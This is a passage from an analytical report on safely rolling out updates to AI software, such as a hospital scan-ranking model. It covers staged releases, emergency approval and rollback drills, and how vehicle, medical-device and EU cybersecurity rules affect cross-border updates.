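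It might give the fix to five hospitals for an hour, then to 50 for two hours, and then to all 500. If scans arrive evenly, the first two stages will process about 1,750 of them, enough for an 83% chance of seeing a crash that affects one scan in 1,000. Cloudflare requires each team to define how it will measure success, roll out the change and respond to a failure before a release, so nobody has to work these out during an emergency.

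**Separate rules for reversible changes.** A company can reasonably release a change faster if it can undo it within minutes. The low figure in the table is too optimistic for a security fix because rolling back reopens the vulnerability. The rule suits threat filters better, provided the change has no permanent effects. An urgent mail rule should quarantine suspicious messages, not delete them, so the provider can release legitimate ones later. Even a reversible change needs a short first stage if it will reach everyone. Cloudflare's engineers could undo their change on 5 December, but its customers still had 25 minutes of errors.

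A temporary shield blocks the attack while the permanent fix goes through its stages. Cloudflare's larger firewall limit was meant to be part of such a shield. The scan company could switch off the vulnerable feature, or accept connections only from the hospitals' own scanners. Attackers may find a way around a shield, and switching off a feature has drawbacks, so the company should set a date for replacing the shield with the permanent fix. Adding a shield is also an urgent change to a live system, so it needs its own short first stage.

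**Rehearsed emergency approval.** Every hour spent looking for someone to approve a fix adds to the harm. At h = 10, a six-hour search adds 2.5 hospital-days, and a half-hour search adds 0.2. The company could name two people on each shift who can jointly approve an urgent release, and write down in advance which steps they may shorten or postpone. They might shorten the soak times and leave the full written review until the next day, but they would always have to load the package in the real program and complete the stage at the first five hospitals.

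The company can rehearse this approval during its monthly rollback drills and check that engineers would not be locked out of their tools, as Cloudflare's were. The drills should also test each emergency switch on everything it might have to turn off, since Cloudflare's switch failed the first time anyone used it on one type of rule.

The company should warn hospitals before an urgent release so that they can have staff ready to work without the ranking. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wants software companies to give their customers such notice voluntarily, according to Matishak. If the flaw is still secret, the notice can give the time of the release without describing the flaw. The company should also count how often it uses the emergency route, because if one release in three uses it, the route has become a way to avoid the normal checks.

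### Whether a disruptive patch is better than waiting

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini interviewed, regards the November disruption as a necessary phase. Steinhauer admits that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, but expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. Steinhauer compares the situation to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

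Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, calls the outages "a failure of implementation". Shah argues that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break, and that the person who approves the patch sees only the recommendation. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches are often released without full testing even though they change components that everything else depends on. Itzchakov sees the speed and scale of change as a separate cause of failure.

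One argument for patching quickly is that outages end, whereas stolen records can't be taken back. JPMorgan's transactions were back to normal by the same evening, according to the Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the NSA's network appeared to be working again by 20 November. The public record probably makes patching look worse than it is, because outages are easy to count and the break-ins that patches prevent are invisible. An argument against patching quickly is that attackers may never use a particular flaw, whereas an outage at a hospital can harm patients the same day.

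Steinhauer's comparison is a good argument for accepting disruption to fix a flaw, but not for updating every hospital at once. When attackers are already using a flaw, the scan company should usually accept some risk of disruption and release the fix that day, but it should still start with a few hospitals. At h = 10, an hour's delay adds about 0.4 hospital-days of expected harm from attacks. With the short stages in the table, that hour also removes about 6 hospital-days of expected harm from a faulty fix. Releasing to all 500 hospitals at once would be better only if the chance of a successful attack reached about 48% a day.

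## Updates that cross national borders

The scan company may not be able to decide alone to move an urgent release from five hospitals to 500 in three hours. Its hospitals are in 12 countries, and some regulators there may expect to be told about the change first, or to approve it. Large suppliers serve many more countries. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 caused problems in at least 74 countries and territories (Hardy 2026, *Did AI break the internet this month?*).

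### What a border changes

Suppose the company is based in Boston and supplies 150 hospitals in the United States, 90 in Great Britain and 260 in ten countries of the European Union. All of them receive the same files, but their scanners, patients and languages differ. If the notes beside the scans appear in ten languages, engineers who read only English could easily miss an error that makes an urgent finding sound routine in Polish.

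Working hours also differ. When a radiologist in Berlin notices at 09:00 that the ranking is wrong, it is 03:00 in Boston. If a bad version has doubled the miss rate and nobody can reverse it until 08:00 Boston time, the 350 European hospitals will miss about 15 additional urgent scans in those five hours, or more if most scans arrive during the European day. The company can avoid this delay by giving an engineer in Europe the authority to order a rollback and access to the signing keys.

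### The rules in December 2026

No single law governs updates to AI components everywhere. These are the main rules that a provider or operator might come under:

| Rule | Status | Before release | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software updates | In force since January 2021 | The carmaker checks and records each update, and seeks approval if it affects what an authority approved | No fixed deadline for reports |
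| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Not in force before 30 January 2027 | The carmaker submits a safety case | The carmaker reports critical and significant events |
| China's rules on over-the-air vehicle updates | In force | The carmaker files each update with the industry ministry, and needs approval for some | The carmaker files a recall plan if the update corrects a safety defect |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, with a delay to 2027 and 2028 proposed | The provider has the system assessed or assesses it | The provider reports a serious incident within 15 days, 10 if someone died, or 2 if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure |
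| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies since May 2021 | The manufacturer gets most software certified by an independent body | The manufacturer reports a serious incident within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | The manufacturer designs the product so that it can receive security updates | The manufacturer gives a first warning of an exploited flaw or severe security incident within 24 hours, and details within 72 |
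| NIS2, the EU directive on network security | National laws due since October 2024 | The operator manages the risk from its suppliers | The operator gives a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, details within 72, and a final report a month later |
| DORA, the EU regulation on financial firms' technology | Applies since 17 January 2025 | The firm tests and approves changes to its systems | The firm reports a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |

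Most of these deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the problem, so a provider with poor monitoring can report very late and still comply with the law.

### Cars

The most developed international rules on updates are for vehicles, and come from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) whose members include Japan, China and the United States. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires carmakers to tell users what an update is for, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile. Carmakers also need a certificate, valid for up to three years, for their whole update process. Before each release, they must check that the update suits the last known hardware and software of every target vehicle, and determine whether the original test results still cover the changed vehicle. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026 for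 every country that applies it, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156* (2026).

In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) lists the ability to restore the previous version after a failed update as one of the requirements. This helps when an update doesn't install properly, but not when it installs correctly and makes the car brake late. The regulation also doesn't require carmakers to release updates in stages.

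In June 2026 the same forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July as the expected date for them to take effect, but the main regulation, number 185, was still a draft then. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will become law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

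Regulation 185 would legally require carmakers to submit a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence that an automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on this case, on the company's safety management and on reports from vehicles in use than on fixed tests with pass marks. That suits software that changes often, but regulators have not settled how much of the case should be reviewed again when an AI model changes. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented an "AI management system" that would regulate a carmaker's process for changing its models, so that each update would not need a new approval, according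 to GlobalAutoRegs. The weakness of such process approval is that no outsider checks a particular version. At about the same time Japan raised concerns about systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

These texts reach national law by two routes. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* distinguishes Regulation 185, under which countries accept one another's approvals, from a parallel global technical regulation that each country writes into its own law. The United States and China use the second route. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, says that a country may adopt all or part of the text, or give written notice that it cannot. China's representative told a UN session in January 2026 that the Chinese regulation builds on the draft and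 adds more detailed provisions. A carmaker that satisfies the UN text may therefore have to meet further requirements in China.

China also requires more checks before release. Under rules from April 2022, a carmaker must register each over-the-air update with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The carmaker can release the update after registering it if it doesn't affect safety or other regulated performance. If the update changes technical details in the vehicle's approval, the carmaker must first have the approval amended. An update to automated driving functions needs the ministry's consent. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened these rules and barred carmakers from using updates to conceal defects. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has covered new vehicle types since January 2026.

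### Europe's overlapping laws

The AI Act's requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The scan company should check the Act's current text before it relies on the later date.

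Once these duties apply, an operator that finds a serious incident will have to tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For medical devices, though, the AI Act will require incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. A missed scan will be reported only through the medical device system, so the company won't have to report the same harm twice.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected products, but not medical devices or cars, which have their own rules. It would apply to a threat filter that a company installs on its own computers. From December 2027, such products must install security updates automatically by default where appropriate, and users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The manufacturer must also supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A provider that does this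 can more often roll back a bad model without reopening a security hole.

A hosted service that customers reach only over the internet is more likely to come under NIS2, and so are many hospitals, as operators. The first warning under NIS2 must state whether the incident could affect other countries, and the authority that receives it informs the countries concerned. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country writes its own version, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 countries that had not finished.

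DORA deals most directly with a supplier's failure. A bank must have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. European supervisors also directly oversee the most important technology suppliers, and named the first 19 in November 2025. Such a supplier from outside the EU has a year to set up a subsidiary there, or financial firms may no longer use it. The authorities then have a company in the EU to question, although the people who can reverse an update may still be on another continent.

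### One bad version in three jurisdictions

Suppose a fault in the release system sends version 31 of the scan model to all 500 hospitals at once, and that version misses 2% of urgent scans instead of 1%. Medical device rules matter most here. A rollback counts as a corrective action, and each jurisdiction has its own rules for reporting corrective actions.

| | Ten EU countries | Great Britain | United States |
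|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 260 | 90 | 150 |
| Extra missed scans a day | 52 | 18 | 30 |
| Report on the rollback | Before it starts, unless it is too urgent to wait | To the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA | Within ten working days of starting, if it reduces a risk to health |
| Report on harm to a patient | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Within 30 days, or five working days if the public faces a substantial risk |

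The company should tell the hospitals first, because they can immediately start reading their routine scans sooner. It should tell the European authorities next. They expect to know about a rollback in advance, but with scans going wrong in ten countries, the company can probably justify starting the rollback at once and reporting it the same morning. It may have to contact an authority in each country, although one of them normally coordinates the investigation. In Britain, either the company or its representative there can file the report, according to the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*. If two manufacturers' devices, such as the model and a scanner, contributed to an incident, each manufacturer should report it. The FDA has the longest deadline, but the company has no reason to wait that long.

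Before the rollback, the engineers should save a complete copy of version 31 with its settings and logs. Until a manufacturer has informed the authorities, EU law forbids it to investigate in a way that alters the device and could spoil later inquiries. A hurried rollback could also destroy evidence those inquiries would need if it overwrites the only copy.

The company then has to decide which missed scans to report. EU law counts an event as serious if it might have led to death or serious harm, so a missed scan can require a report even if the patient was unharmed. If a company can't rule out its device as a cause, it has to report by the deadline for that kind of event, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL (2024). Emergo adds that a serious decline in a patient's health counts as anticipated if the manufacturer had already listed it among the known risks, which gives the company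 15 days to report instead of 10. The scan company's risk documents certainly list missed urgent scans, but relying on the longer deadline would be unwise when the miss rate has just doubled.

### When regulators want different things

Suppose the German authority orders a return to version 30 that day. In the United States, the company's change plan covers new versions but doesn't mention going back to old ones, so the company concludes that it needs the FDA's agreement, which takes five days. If the American hospitals kept using version 31 during that time, they would have 150 extra missed scans.

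Switching the ranking off may need no approval, but it would probably be worse than keeping version 31. Even with this version, 98% of the American hospitals' 3,000 urgent scans a day go to the front of the queue. Without a ranking, all 3,000 would wait in order of arrival. The hospitals would do better to keep version 31 for five days and bring in extra radiologists to read the routine scans within a few hours. The choice would be different if version 31 missed half of all urgent scans, or always missed one dangerous condition.

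The company could have avoided the conflict by writing rollback into its American plan, naming the versions it may return to and the tests each one needs. The last known good version may also differ between countries. If American hospitals moved straight from version 28 to version 31, they have not used version 30, and it may never have been lawful there. Each hospital's computer should therefore keep a version that works and is approved in that country.

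A hosted model makes conflicting orders harder to obey. If all 500 hospitals send their scans to the same servers, the company can't restore version 30 for Germany and keep version 31 for the United States unless it can route requests by country. Without that ability, obeying one regulator's order changes the product in countries where that regulator has no authority.

### Countries on different versions

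Suppose one of the 12 countries, with 50 hospitals, takes 90 days to approve each version separately. The company would probably submit one version each quarter, so these hospitals would always run a model between 13 and 26 weeks old.

This protects them from a bad release that the company withdraws within a week, since they would never install it. It also gives everyone else a little protection. If the 12 countries were spread evenly over four versions, a fault in the newest weights would reach about 125 hospitals instead of 500. Running separate versions does not help with a fault they all share, such as an old bug in the serving software.

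Delay does the most harm when the company needs to fix such a fault. In the earlier model of an urgent fix, a 1% daily chance of a successful attack justified about 17 hours of staging. If the 50 hospitals had to wait 90 days under the same threat, their expected loss would be 50 × 0.01 × 90, or 45 hospital-days. That is more than five times the total expected harm to all 500 hospitals under the 17-hour schedule. A regulator that reviews each version needs a faster route for security fixes, or the delay will harm patients more than the review protects them.

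Support also becomes harder. With four versions in use, the engineers have to build and test each security fix four times. If each takes them a day, the last group of hospitals gets the fix three days after the first. A hospital may also report a fault that the company corrected months ago in a version the hospital is not yet allowed to install. Comparing countries on different versions is also a poor way to measure an update's effect, because a difference in miss rates between Britain on version 31 and Spain on version 28 could come from the patients or the scanners. The company would learn more by comparing each country with its own past results.

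A reasonable compromise would be to let the weights differ between countries but keep the serving software the same, so that the company could send one security fix to everyone. The shared software would then be the most likely source of a common-cause failure, so its updates would need the most careful staging.

### Releasing country by country

National borders are a convenient way to divide a staged rollout. A country often has its own servers, support staff and regulator, so the company can stop a release there without affecting other countries, and it has to report to only one authority if the first stage goes wrong. This works only if problems can't spread across the border in some other way. For example, Google's region-by-region release in 2025 did not prevent its later outage.

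Countries also differ in how much evidence they provide. The 90 British hospitals do 1,800 urgent scans a day, so within a day they would collect the 790 cases needed to detect a doubled miss rate. A country with eight hospitals would need about five days.

An objection to this method is that it tests products on one population for the benefit of another. The scan company might choose a first country because its regulator asks few questions or its courts award little compensation. Patients and voters there have no say in the choice. Starting with the same country every time is hard to defend, even though some country has to go first and that country also gets the improvements first. If one bad version reached hospitals every four years, that country would be the first to receive all three bad versions over 12 years. If the company instead drew the first of its 12 countries at random for each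 release, any given country would have a 23% chance of receiving at least one of them first (1 − (11/12)³).

The company could instead put hospitals from five countries in the first stage. This seems fairer, and it shows more about how the update handles different languages and scanners, but a single fault may then involve five authorities. I expect the extra paperwork to be worth it for the weekly update, because bad versions are rare and the differences between countries matter every week.

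Success in one country can also be misleading when the model treats each kind of patient exactly the same everywhere. Suppose a version misses 6% of urgent scans that show tuberculosis and 0.8% of all others. In a country where tuberculosis accounts for 1% of urgent scans, the overall miss rate is

0.01 × 6% + 0.99 × 0.8% ≈ 0.85%

and the version passes the 1% limit. Where tuberculosis accounts for 20%, the rate is

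0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 0.8% = 1.84%

and the version fails badly. The company can make this calculation before the second country installs anything, if it knows the miss rate for each condition. A first stage in a low-tuberculosis country may not reveal that rate. Ninety hospitals there would see about 36 urgent tuberculosis scans in two days, and there is an 11% chance that the model would miss none of them. It would be better to include a few hospitals from the second country early. The calculation also assumes that tuberculosis looks the same to the model on both countries' scanners, which only scans from the second country can confirm.

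### How regulators work together

Mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's approval, has the best evidence of use. The European Commission (2025) credits the UN's mutual recognition system for vehicles with allowing the EU to replace more than 50 of its own directives with shared rules. This shows that governments rely on the system, but not that its approvals make updates safer.

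A country that recognizes another country's approval can become dependent on the authority that granted it. Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft of Regulation 185 belonged to every authority or only to the one that granted the approval, and Britain's representative answered that only the granting authority had them. The receiving country may also know little about what the first authority checked. GlobalAutoRegs records a June 2026 proposal by carmakers and their suppliers that a manufacturer with a cybersecurity certificate from one country should give another country's authority more information on request. If 12 countries accept one approval, components in all of them will tend to receive the same version at the same time, after a single check that may have missed a fault.

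Sharing incident reports lets each country keep its right to decide, and it would probably help the scan company more. Suppose each of the 12 countries receives one report of a missed collapsed lung in the same week. No authority would see a pattern in a single case, but 12 cases with the same version number would stand out. This works only if the countries collect comparable reports. The American rules for automated vehicles now require reports of the most severe crashes within five days and of others monthly, and NHTSA has stopped asking several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. The European Commission specifies separately which data manufacturers must report under the EU's own approval rules. In October 2026 it proposed measurable criteria for classifying events under the UN rules, longer reporting forms and confidentiality rules for shared data,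 according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulators could start more simply by putting the version number and the file's digital fingerprint on every report.

Joint emergency contacts matter mainly in the first hours of an incident. NIS2 gives the EU a network of national incident-response teams and another, EU-CyCLONe, for officials who manage large cyber crises. Vehicle regulators are at an earlier stage, since the UN group has yet to adopt the emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures that the Commission included in its October proposals. There is little public evidence that such contacts have shortened an outage caused by a faulty update, partly because regulators rarely publish what they told one another.

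The scan company doesn't have to wait for them. It can keep a list of who to call in each of the 12 countries, what language to use, and who can agree to a rollback at night. If it calls three countries in each monthly rollback drill, it will test the whole list every four months and find the numbers that nobody answers.
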